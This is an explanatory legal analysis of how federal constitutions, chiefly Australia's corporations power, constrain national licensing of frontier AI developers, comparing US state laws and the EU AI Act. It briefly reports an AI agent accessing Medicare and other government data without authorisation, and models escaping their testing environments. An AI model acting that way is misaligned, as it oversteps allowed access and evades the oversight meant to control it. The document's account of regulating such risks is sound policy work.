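# Constitutional limits on national regulation of frontier AI developers, and cooperative federal schemes

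## What a national AI law must satisfy in a federation

In federations such as Australia, the United States, Canada and India, the constitution divides the power to make laws between a national parliament and the parliaments of the states or provinces. A national law, including one on artificial intelligence (AI), has no force if the constitution leaves its subject to the states, and the courts will set it aside when someone with standing challenges it. The constitutions of the United States, Canada and Australia date mainly from 1787, 1867 and 1901, and none mentions computers. A national AI law in these countries therefore has to come under an older subject, usually companies or trade.

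The laws at issue here apply to frontier developers, the organisations (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators usually define the group by the computing power used in training, by revenue or by both. Nearly all of these developers are companies today, so a constitutional power over companies is an obvious place to start. However, a university or a government department could also train a large model, and that power may not reach them. The states or provinces may have to fill the gap.

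### How a federation divides lawmaking

Federal constitutions usually list the national legislature's powers and leave the rest to the states, as Australia's does. Section 51 lists about forty subjects on which the Commonwealth (national) Parliament may legislate, including interstate and overseas trade, taxation, defence and certain corporations. Section 107 preserves the powers the states held before federation, except those the Constitution takes away from them. Both levels may legislate on most of the listed subjects, but the national law prevails under section 109 if the two conflict. Similarly, Article I, section 8 of the US Constitution lists most of Congress's powers, and the Tenth Amendment reserves the remaining powers to the states or the people.

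Canada's constitution lists federal and provincial subjects of legislation, and gives the federal Parliament any subject on neither list. This residual power is narrower than it sounds, because the provincial list includes "Property and Civil Rights in the Province", which covers most private law and the regulation of most business.

Four terms come up whenever a court tests a law against such a list.

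- **Head of power:** a subject on which a constitution lets the national parliament make laws. Section 51(xx) of the Australian Constitution, for example, covers foreign corporations and "trading or financial corporations formed within the limits of the Commonwealth". Australian lawyers call these bodies constitutional corporations.
- **Characterisation:** the court's step of deciding what a law is about, and so whether it falls under a head of power. In *Murphyores v Commonwealth* (1976) the High Court of Australia treated a ban on exporting mineral sands without ministerial approval as a law about overseas trade, even though the minister was weighing the environmental damage from mining on Fraser Island.
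- **Reading down:** interpreting an over-wide law narrowly so that it stays within power. A court might read a duty on "any person" as a duty on "any constitutional corporation".
- **Severance:** removing the invalid part of a law and keeping the rest. In *New York v United States* (1992) the US Supreme Court struck out a clause that forced states to take ownership of radioactive waste, and left the rest of the statute standing.

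Australian and Canadian courts characterise laws differently. In Australia a law can have several characters, and it is enough that one of them falls under a head of power. Canadian courts look for the law's dominant character, or "pith and substance". In *R v Morgentaler* (1993), Nova Scotia argued that its statute confining certain medical procedures to hospitals was a health measure. The Supreme Court of Canada found that it was in substance a criminal law against abortion clinics, and only the federal Parliament can make criminal law. An Australian drafter can therefore concede that a law requiring a licence to train AI models is about computing, so long as it is also about corporations, whereas a Canadian drafter has to say which of the two it is mainly about.

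A drafter should not rely on reading down or severance to save a law that exceeds national power. The Commonwealth's Acts Interpretation Act 1901 requires courts to construe every Act so as not to exceed that power, but a court still needs some indication in the text of where Parliament would have wanted the narrower limit.

### Limits of competence and limits of rights

All of this concerns competence, meaning which parliament may pass a given law. A constitution may also protect rights, such as freedom of speech, and these bind a parliament even on subjects within its power.

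Lawyers can easily confuse limits on a parliament's competence with limits that protect rights. In 1950 the Commonwealth Parliament passed an Act that dissolved the Australian Communist Party and allowed the government to exclude people it declared to be communists from public employment. The High Court struck the Act down in 1951, by six judges to one. The judges decided the case on competence, mainly on the reach of the defence power. An American reader would expect a ruling on freedom of association, but the Australian Constitution has no such guarantee. Parliament had filled the Act's preamble with statements that the party threatened the country. The majority held that Parliament could not give itself power by asserting the facts on which that power depended. By the same reasoning, a preamble about catastrophic risk would not by itself turn an AI licensing scheme into a defence law.

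Constitutional rights will constrain AI legislation most in the United States. A duty to publish a safety framework compels a company to speak, and a ban on releasing a model may restrict speech. In *Junger v Daley* (2000), a dispute over export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The same reasoning may not cover a model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), because people do not write or read them. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects expression but allows reasonable limits that a government can justify. Australian judges have inferred from the Constitution a narrower freedom of communication about political matters.

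If the national parliament lacks competence to pass a law, the states or provinces usually have it, and the two levels of government can make the law together. But a law that breaches free speech guarantees is invalid whichever level passes it, because those guarantees bind both levels in all three countries. The rest of the analysis covers competence and assumes that the drafter will check the rights questions separately.

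### Why Australia, the United States and Canada, and how India differs

Australia, the United States and Canada share a common-law tradition, and in each the highest court has struck down national laws because the legislature lacked the power to make them. But their constitutions grant different powers over business. Australia's corporations power covers a kind of legal person, while the American commerce power covers an activity, commerce with foreign nations and among the states. Canada's Parliament has power over "the Regulation of Trade and Commerce", which is worded more broadly than the American power, but the courts have read it narrowly since *Citizens Insurance Co v Parsons* (1881). It also has a general power over criminal law, which neither the Commonwealth Parliament nor Congress has. The same AI bill could therefore be valid in one country and invalid in another, whatever its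 merits. Australia and Canada also have long experience of negotiating national schemes for companies and securities, including some expensive failures.

The Indian Constitution is more explicit than Australia's about national power over corporations. Its Seventh Schedule divides subjects into a Union list, a State list and a concurrent list. Entry 43 of the Union list covers the "incorporation, regulation and winding up" of trading corporations, including banks, insurers and other financial corporations. Entry 44 adds corporations, trading or not, whose objects extend beyond one State. Neither "incorporation" nor "regulation" appears in section 51(xx) of the Australian Constitution, so Australian courts have had to work out how much of each the section allows. An Indian drafter who wants to license AI companies can rely on the word "regulation", which leaves far less room for dispute about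 whether the power extends to licensing.

Even this text does not cover every organisation. Entry 43 excludes co-operative societies and entry 44 excludes universities, while entry 32 of the State list gives the States power over universities and unincorporated societies. India's drafter would therefore need a second source of power to regulate a university that trains a frontier model. The Union Parliament could try other entries, including one on standards in research institutions, or its residuary power.

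### Australia's proposals for frontier companies

The Australian government is writing a national AI law, so the extent of its constitutional power is now a practical question. It announced national AI standards on 15 July 2026 (Prime Minister of Australia, *AI in Australia's interests*) and aims to have legislation by early 2027 (Prime Minister of Australia, *Meeting of National Cabinet*, 2026).

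The first detailed proposals came in September, in *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). Most of the paper concerns the energy, water and community effects of large data centres, but one part deals with conditions for AI training. According to a summary by the legal news service Mondaq (2026), the government may set baseline safety and security conditions for laboratories that it authorises to carry out large-scale training in Australia. Those laboratories might, for example, have to tell Australian authorities about certain AI incidents. The government also sought views on what other information developers should hand over and how the conditions could keep pace with the technology. Submissions closed on 9 October.

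Those conditions would bind a developer only if it trains in Australia, so one that trains in Texas and sells to customers in Sydney would escape them. Events soon exposed this gap. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that acts on its own over many steps) had taken information without authorisation from a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, an Associated Press story in Boston 25 News. The agent had also reached other federal and state data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor but the incident unacceptable.

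On 10 November the government announced a wider plan. The ministers' joint statement, quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, extends the duties to "all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia". The duties would now apply to companies because they operate in the Australian market, wherever they train their models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties: a frontier company would have to keep security controls in place through development and deployment, identify and manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of its models, notify the government rapidly of incidents, maintain and publish a safety and security framework, and respond to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise.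 Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that officials expect the Institute to carry out the evaluations.

The announcement came without a draft bill, a commencement date or a threshold. Piper Alderman lists the definition of "frontier AI company" as the first open question, and notes that it might depend on computing power, capability, revenue or something else. The word "company" matters as much as the threshold. If Parliament keeps it, the law will stay close to the scope of the corporations power, but it won't cover developers that aren't companies.

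Criminal law is also under discussion. Government agencies reviewed the Medicare incident and made 18 recommendations, all of which the government accepted. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, reported that the recommendations include criminal punishment for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and an offence for developers whose model causes harm they did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Canada's Parliament could start from its criminal law power, but the Commonwealth Parliament would have to attach each offence to some other head of power.

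The Commonwealth Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence then made 46 recommendations. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee wants evaluators to work inside laboratories with "employee-like access" to their systems, and it wants clear deadlines for reporting incidents. Laboratories that train offshore might meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. Regulators could not penalise a company using what it must report about possible unauthorised activity, but they could still investigate independently. The committee also recommends a licence for AI infrastructure such as large data centres, but leaves open who would issue it and how it would fit with planning approvals, which are largely a state matter. In *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom*, released the same day as the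 report, the Australian Academy of Science renewed its call for a levy of 2.5 per cent on the revenue of AI companies and data centre operators. A levy would involve the taxation power and, under section 55 of the Constitution, would need its own Act. A package this broad may well rely on several heads of power.

### The illustrative bill

Testing whether a law is constitutional requires a specific text, so this section uses the illustrative bill below. No government has proposed it, and it is deliberately broader than the Australian plan.

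1. **Application.** This Act applies to any person who trains an AI model with more than 10^26 operations.
2. **Licence.** The person must hold a licence from the national regulator before training begins.
3. **Safety framework.** The person must publish a framework for managing serious risks from the model.
4. **Incident reports.** The person must report serious incidents to the regulator.
5. **Independent evaluation.** The person must give independent evaluators access to the model.
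6. **Halt orders.** The regulator may order the person to halt the training or supply of the model.

An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, does 4 × 10^19 a second. It reaches 10^26 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. California's frontier AI statute of 2025 also uses the 10^26 figure.

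Clauses 3, 4 and 5 follow duties that the Australian government announced in November. Clause 2 is stricter, because the September consultation considered authorisation only for training inside Australia, and the committee's licence is for infrastructure. Clause 6 matches none of the six announced duties. It is the harshest power in the bill and the one a developer would have most reason to challenge in court.

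Clause 1 causes most of the constitutional difficulty. It does not mention corporations, trade or a border, so nothing in its wording ties the bill to a head of power. The meaning of "person" also varies by country. The Australian Commonwealth's Acts Interpretation Act extends the word to bodies politic, which can include a state government. The equivalent American statute lists corporations, partnerships and individuals but no governments, and the US Supreme Court presumes that "person" excludes them. In the tests that follow, we assume that a definition elsewhere in the bill includes partnerships and public bodies.

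### The six test developers

The tests apply the bill to six hypothetical developers. Each has trained, or is about to train, one model above the threshold. "State" includes Canadian provinces.

| Test developer | Assumed facts |
|---|---|
| Foreign company | Has its incorporation and its training abroad; sells access to customers in the country |
| Local trading company | Has its incorporation and its training in the country; lives on subscriptions |
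| University laboratory | Belongs to a university that a state statute created; trains with research grants and sells very little |
| Non-profit | Has local incorporation; lives on donations and releases its model as open weights, free for anyone to download and run |
| Unincorporated partnership | Consists of individuals who pool their money and rent chips, and who have never formed a company |
| State government agency | Trains a model for the state's own hospitals and sells nothing |

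The foreign company and the local trading company resemble the developers that exist now. The other four are also plausible. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per chip per hour, the 29-day run described above costs about 140 million dollars, excluding salaries and failed attempts. A state government, a well-endowed university or a group of wealthy individuals could pay that. The partnership poses a particular problem for the drafter because its founders can choose their legal form. If a licence binds only companies, a developer could avoid it by operating as a partnership, although the partners would then be personally liable for the business's debts.

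## Choosing whether to regulate companies, AI systems or activities

A drafter could write a licence that binds only companies, or could instead regulate the AI model or the act of training it. Each choice covers a different set of developers and calls for a different kind of constitutional power.

### Companies, models and activities

A company is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and be sued for its debts. The law can hold its directors responsible for some of what it does, and courts can seize its assets. A regulator can license it, fine it or ask a court to wind it up. Its place of incorporation can determine whether a national parliament has power over it.

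An AI model is a file, and one with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Anyone who holds the file, including a thief, can copy it, change it by further training or run it without telling the developer. Someone who can only send the model questions may still be able to distil it, which means training a smaller model on its answers until the smaller one does many of the same tasks nearly as well. A model cannot owe a duty, pay a fine or appear in court, so a law on AI models has to place its duties on people or organisations and can use the model only to identify which ones.

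Courts sometimes act directly against a thing, as when an admiralty court arrests a ship and holds it until the owner pays a debt. This works because there is only one ship and it is in the harbour. AI models are harder to seize because they can be copied. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the facial recognition models it had built from its users' pictures. The order bound the company, so it would not have affected any copies that strangers had already downloaded.

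The third option is to regulate an activity, such as training a model, deploying it (making it available to others) or running a data centre. A rule about training applies to anyone who trains a model, whatever their legal form, so it can cover the unincorporated partnership and the state agency among the test developers. A rule about deployment can cover the foreign company that trains abroad, but it does not cover a developer that keeps its model for its own use. Data centres are the easiest to inspect because they stay in one place and use a lot of electricity, though the operator may not know what a customer is training on rented chips.

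Compliance is also harder to check for some activities than for others. Koonin (2026), a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, thinks regulating how people apply AI within a country is broadly feasible. He is more doubtful about regulating frontier development worldwide, partly because governments would struggle to verify what developers are doing.

A drafter can combine these options, because who owes a duty, what triggers the law and what conduct the duty covers are separate decisions. In the illustrative bill, any person can owe the duties, and the trigger is training a model above a certain size. Another bill might use the same trigger but impose the duties only on companies.

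### The case for regulating companies

Entity-based regulation attaches duties to a company because of what it is or does as a whole, not to each model or use. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by the policy researcher Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, makes the case for this approach. It starts from the weaknesses of training compute (the amount of computation used in training) as a trigger for regulation. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it has more computing time for each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

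Compute thresholds have practical advantages. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that training compute correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model and is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. A high threshold also exempts smaller developers automatically. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that when scale was the main driver of progress, regulators could identify the leading companies by tracking chips and energy.

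Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that training computation will stay easy to measure. Developers use existing models to generate training data for new ones, and a regulator would have to decide whether that computation counts. Training runs fail and restart from an earlier point, so some computation is repeated. A model that keeps learning after release has no obvious end to its training. States could answer these questions differently, so a model might be covered in one state but not another, even if both statutes set the same threshold.

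The model is also an unstable unit to regulate because it changes so often. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers already update their models' weights almost weekly. If a law requires disclosures for every "new model", someone has to decide which updates count as new models. An entity-based law could avoid that decision by having the company report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or deploying.

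Some risks come from how a developer operates rather than from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models: a highly capable agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a weaker model that does. A regulator who examined either model alone might not be worried, but the company could run them together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure of internal process can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. By contrast, what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous.

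Their sample clause covers any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect frontier companies and their spending to change more slowly than models do, so legislators would need to revise the trigger less often. A high spending threshold also exempts start-ups.

Rules on how people use AI tend to apply much more widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI used in consequential decisions, including hiring. As they read it, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A court might have rejected this unsympathetic reading, but an employer that skipped the assessment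 would have risked breaking the law.

A law that regulates companies can be lenient or strict. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe options ranging from simple disclosure to supervision as close as that of nuclear power plants, without endorsing any. Ball distrusts a single government regulator and proposes that private bodies certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability when users misuse their models. A proposal in Lawfare would make every frontier developer a member of a self-regulatory organisation whose rules it would have to follow. Both schemes need organisations that can join them and follow their rules.

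### Objections and replies

Small developers may become dangerous too. Ball estimates that a capability available only at high cost today will be about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion to develop this year would cost $10 million in two years, so a newcomer could match it while spending one per cent of the amount in the sample clause.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based regulation may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread this way, but reply that the largest developers will still create risks of their own, which someone has to investigate. If a manageable number of smaller firms build the dangerous systems, legislators could write a second entity-based law for them. They admit they have no very good answer beyond that. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that restricting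 who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty. Their reply justifies a law on large companies as a first step, but a country that stopped there would be relying on expensive models remaining more capable than cheaper ones.

Companies can also split up to stay under a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already deal with this. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", holding owners liable for their company's debts, and banking regulators check whether firms are under common control. Because only a few companies are at the frontier, bad-faith restructuring should be easy to spot.

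They are probably too confident about veil piercing. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), an asbestos injury case, the English Court of Appeal refused to treat a corporate group as a single company and accepted that a group may use separate subsidiaries to keep future liabilities away from the parent. Common-control tests are more reliable because legislators write them into the statute. The sample clause has no such test, so a developer spending $1.2 billion a year could split the spending equally between two subsidiaries, and neither would meet the definition as written.

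Open weights raise a different problem because the developer gives up control of the model once it publishes them. Ball acknowledges that these developers often cannot monitor how people use their models, and that malicious users can remove the safeguards, often with little computing power. But he judged in April 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the additional risk. An entity-based law can require the non-profit among the test developers to assess its model and report the results before it publishes the weights. After publication, the regulator can still penalise the non-profit for breaking those rules but cannot make it recall the copies.

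The risk may also follow the model to a new owner. Under New York's first frontier AI statute, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, a developer's duties passed to the buyer if the developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a model and kept none. The clause would not have covered open-weight releases, since a person who downloads a model does not acquire full rights in it. The statute no longer contains the clause, and a buyer that has not trained any models no longer meets the definition of a developer.

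Finally, a regulator that deals with the same few companies every week may come to share their views. Ball treats this as a central problem for entity-based regulation and hopes that competition between private certifying bodies would reduce it. However, developers could then choose the most lenient body, and his proposal includes safeguards against that.

### How the current laws define a frontier developer

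Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have combined the approaches. Under California's definitions, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates, which are any persons that control the developer, are under its control, or share a controller with it.

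New York adopted the same definitions by amending its original law. The original RAISE Act applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, and to models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the cost tests with California's compute and revenue tests and removed the rule on distilled models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

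Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois statute, SB 315, closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two statutes. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* confirms the $500 million revenue test and notes that many of the main obligations begin only in 2028. The most important addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

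The European Union's AI Act classifies models, and places additional duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Regulators presume that a model poses this risk once its training passes 10^25 operations. California's threshold is ten times higher (DLA Piper, 2025). The provider can contest the EU presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The provider's revenue does not affect the classification, although it affects the maximum fine.

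| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold | Affiliates | Who can be a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | $500 million, for the fuller duties | Revenue counts together | Any "person", which the act does not define |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | $500 million, for the fuller duties | Revenue counts together | Individuals, companies, partnerships and other non-government bodies, including groups acting in concert |
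| Illinois SB 315 | Follows California and New York | $500 million, for most duties | Uses California's definition | Frontier developers, on the shared model |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, as a presumption | None | No effect on classification | Individuals, companies and public bodies that supply the EU market |

The definitions of "person" affect several of the test developers. New York's definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), includes the partnership but not the state agency. The statute also exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they are doing academic research. A university laboratory there could train a model above the threshold for a research project and have no obligations under the act, though it might lose the exemption if it started selling access to the model.

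The revenue test also has some odd results. It counts gross revenue from any source, so a Californian university with a large hospital could be a large frontier developer. A start-up that has raised $2 billion from investors but sells nothing has little or no revenue, so it would have only the lighter duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover the start-up as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion in a year.

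### Applying the thresholds

Suppose that five developers operate in California and New York and also sell access to their models in the EU. None has an affiliate.

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue last year | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above every threshold | 1.1 × 10^26 | $510 million | Large frontier developer | Additional duties |
| Just below on compute | 0.9 × 10^26 | $510 million | Outside the law | Additional duties |
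| Just below on revenue | 1.1 × 10^26 | $490 million | Frontier developer with lighter duties | Additional duties |
| Just above the EU threshold | 1.1 × 10^25 | $20 million | Outside the law | Additional duties |
| Just below the EU threshold | 0.9 × 10^25 | $20 million | Outside the law | No additional duties unless the Commission designates the model |

On the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier, training takes about 26 days with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and about 32 days with 1.1 × 10^26. A developer could avoid the American laws by stopping six days early. However, both states include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (later training that rewards good answers) in the total. A developer that uses 0.9 × 10^26 operations to build the basic model and another 0.2 × 10^26 to refine it reaches 1.1 × 10^26, so the law applies.

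Missing the revenue threshold by $10 million makes less difference. The developer with $490 million in revenue still has to publish a short report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York. It does not have to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's civil penalties for failing to publish or report also apply only to large frontier developers, so this developer would not face them.

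Suppose a developer with $700 million in revenue splits into two companies under a common parent. One trains the model, using 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and earns $300 million. The other sells subscriptions and earns $400 million. Neither reaches $500 million alone, but the statutes count their revenue together, so the company that trains the model remains a large frontier developer.

Companies might avoid regulation by splitting the training itself. If one company builds the basic model with 0.7 × 10^26 operations and its sister company refines it with another 0.4 × 10^26, the finished model has used 1.1 × 10^26. But the statutes measure the computing power that "the person" used to train the model, and they combine affiliates only for revenue. On a literal reading, neither company is a frontier developer in California. New York's statute addresses this by defining "person" to include a group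 acting in concert. A Californian court might reach the same result by considering the act's purpose, but a drafter elsewhere could remove the doubt by counting affiliates' computing power as well as their revenue.

The same wording leaves out a third party who downloads an open-weights model and modifies it. If training the original took 2 × 10^26 operations and the modification takes 10^22, the third party has used one twenty-thousandth as much computation and is not a frontier developer, even though the modified model may be more dangerous than the original.

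New York's abandoned cost test used average market prices for cloud computing, so its effective threshold could change without anyone amending it. The 29-day run priced earlier at about $140 million is above the $100 million limit, but if the rental price of chips halved, the same run would cost about $70 million and fall below it. A developer could then use up to 1.44 × 10^26 operations before the law applied. A fixed compute threshold has the opposite effect, covering more developers as chips get cheaper. California has asked its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training begins that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check.

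### Duties that begin before release

Product regulation usually centres on a finished article that someone sells. Some of the risks from a frontier model may materialise before it is sold. Employees may have been using it for months, a thief may have copied it, or it may have escaped from a test environment. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mentions recent incidents in which models that developers were using internally escaped their testing environments. A law that applied only on deployment would have imposed no duties at that stage. California's definition of "deploy" even excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation.

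Product law can apply before a product is sold. Drug regulators, for example, control clinical trials long before they approve a medicine. But the molecule in a trial stays the same from one patient to the next, whereas a model's weights change throughout training, and its abilities may be hard to measure until training ends. If the law covers only dangerous models, a regulator will often have to wait to find out whether it applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a law would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities.

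A company can owe duties before it releases a model. Under California's act, a large frontier developer must have a framework that covers heavy internal use of its models, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York imposes similar duties. An official can enforce these duties by asking the company for its records, without first establishing what the unreleased model can do.

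New York goes further by requiring a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement, naming its main owners and contacts, before it develops a frontier model in the state. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also lists disclosure statements and fees among the Illinois requirements. New York's requirement is milder than the licence in clause 2 of the illustrative bill, because the regulator receives the information but does not decide whether training may begin. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company it could apply to.

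Some duties in the American statutes still depend on the model rather than the company. California encourages developers to report critical incidents involving their smaller models but does not require it. A large frontier developer could therefore have a serious incident with a distilled model and have no duty under that act to report it. A more fully entity-based law would cover every model the company builds.

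### How the choice affects constitutional power

The wording of clause 1 affects which power a national parliament can use, because some constitutional powers are over kinds of persons and others are over kinds of activity or harm. A drafter could rewrite the clause in at least three ways:

- **A kind of person:** "any corporation that, together with its affiliates, spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development". This suits a power over corporations, such as Australia's.
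- **A kind of activity:** "any person who sells access to a frontier model across a state or national border". This suits a power over commerce, such as that of the US Congress.
- **A kind of harm:** "any person who releases a model knowing that it gives substantial help in making a biological weapon". This suits a power over criminal law, such as that of Canada's Parliament.

The first version does not cover the partnership, and the second does not cover a state agency that trains a model for its own hospitals. The third leaves most of the bill's duties without a basis, because a developer should publish a safety framework whether or not its model turns out to be dangerous.

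A court will look at what the law does, so wording alone does not secure the power. A Canadian court could decide that a licence for companies is mainly about doing business within a province, even if the clause describes it differently. In Australia, a law can be characterised as dealing with several subjects, so a drafter can put the main duties on corporations and then apply the same duties to other developers under a second power. The first step there is to establish how far the corporations power extends.

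## Testing the bill against Australia's corporations power

Section 51(xx) of the Australian Constitution lets the Commonwealth Parliament legislate "with respect to" constitutional corporations, which are foreign corporations and any "trading or financial corporations formed within the limits of the Commonwealth". The High Court has been ruling on what Parliament may do to these bodies since 1909, and its decisions determine how much of the illustrative bill could be valid.

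### The text, phrase by phrase

- **"With respect to"** requires a real connection between the law and the corporations. A law that applies to corporations only because it applies to everyone does not have that connection.
- **"Foreign corporations"** are corporations formed outside Australia. The words "trading or financial" do not qualify them, so a foreign charity or university comes within the power as easily as a foreign software company.
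- **"Trading or financial corporations"** narrows the range of Australian bodies. A trading corporation sells goods or services, and a financial corporation deals in money, as a bank does. Few AI developers deal in money, so for Australian developers nearly everything depends on trade.
- **"Formed within the limits of the Commonwealth"** means formed in Australia. The High Court has held that it also means already formed, so Parliament cannot use the power to create companies.

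All the powers in section 51 are also "subject to this Constitution". Parliament could not, for example, use the corporations power to abolish the jury trials that section 80 guarantees for indictable offences.

### The narrow reading of 1909

In September 1908 the Comptroller-General of Customs suspected Huddart Parker, a shipping company formed in Victoria, of offences in the coal trade. He demanded written answers from the company and its manager, William Appleton. Both refused, and a Melbourne court fined each of them £5. They appealed, and the High Court of Australia gave the first major ruling on section 51(xx) in *Huddart, Parker and Co. Proprietary Limited v Moorehead* (1909).

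The Australian Industries Preservation Act 1906 prohibited the same anti-competitive conduct in two sets of provisions. Sections 4 and 7 applied to "any person", but only in interstate and overseas trade, over which Parliament has a separate power. Sections 5 and 8 covered all trade in Australia, including trade within a single state, but applied only to the corporations described in section 51(xx). Four of the five judges held sections 5 and 8 invalid.

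Chief Justice Griffith reasoned that because the Constitution gave Parliament power over interstate and overseas trade, it reserved trade within a state to the state parliaments. Other Commonwealth powers could extend to that trade only if their words were clear, and he found section 51(xx) ambiguous. He wrote that the wider reading would let Parliament decide which staff a trading company employed, their hours and their pay.

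Justice Higgins reached the same result without relying on any powers reserved to the states. Because the sections imposed obligations concerning trade, he concluded that the law was about trade, not corporations. Otherwise, he warned, Parliament could forbid companies to have atheists or Baptists as officers. His method required each law to have one dominant subject, which Australian courts no longer require.

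The 1909 reasoning would have had odd consequences for the illustrative bill. Griffith accepted that Parliament could keep a trading corporation out of a field of business, so the licence in clause 2 might have survived. But he denied that Parliament could control the operations of a corporation that had lawfully entered the field, which would have ruled out the halt orders in clause 6. Higgins thought Parliament could require companies to publish information, file returns and submit to audits, so he might have accepted parts of clauses 3, 4 and 5.

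Justice Isaacs, who had promoted the Act as Attorney-General, dissented. He pointed out that the majority would let the Commonwealth shut a company out of business but not fine it, and compared this to letting the Commonwealth hang a man but leaving fines to the states. He thought the power covered a corporation's dealings with outsiders, but not its wages, working hours or internal management. Even that reading would be too narrow for an AI law, because a developer that trains a model and uses it only in-house has not yet dealt with any outsider.

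Appleton lost his appeal. All five judges upheld section 15B, which let the Comptroller-General compel answers about suspected offences. Appleton had argued that this was judicial power, which only courts may exercise. The judges reasoned that an official who investigates a suspected offence does not decide anyone's rights. The same reasoning would help an AI regulator defend a power to demand incident reports or send evaluators into a laboratory, although only a court could convict the developer of an offence.

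### How the Court abandoned that reading

Griffith's doctrine of reserved state powers lasted until 1920, when the High Court of Australia decided *Amalgamated Society of Engineers v Adelaide Steamship Co*, known as the *Engineers' Case*. An engineers' union had sought a federal industrial award against employers across Australia, including sawmills and an engineering works owned by the government of Western Australia. The state argued that its enterprises were beyond Commonwealth control. The court rejected that argument five to one and overruled several of its early decisions.

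The majority, which included Isaacs, reversed Griffith's order of reasoning. It held that a court must first give each Commonwealth power its natural meaning, and that the states keep whatever remains. This removed the main basis for *Huddart Parker*, but the Court did not overrule it for another half-century.

The opportunity came with the Trade Practices Act 1965. The Act listed certain business agreements as "examinable" and required their registration, according to *Strickland v. Rocla Concrete Pipes Ltd* (1972), a case note in the Melbourne University Law Review. Three companies faced charges over one such agreement. The Commonwealth Industrial Court unanimously dismissed the charges, according to *Strickland v. Rocla Concrete Pipes Ltd and Others*, a note in the Federal Law Review. The prosecution appealed to the High Court.

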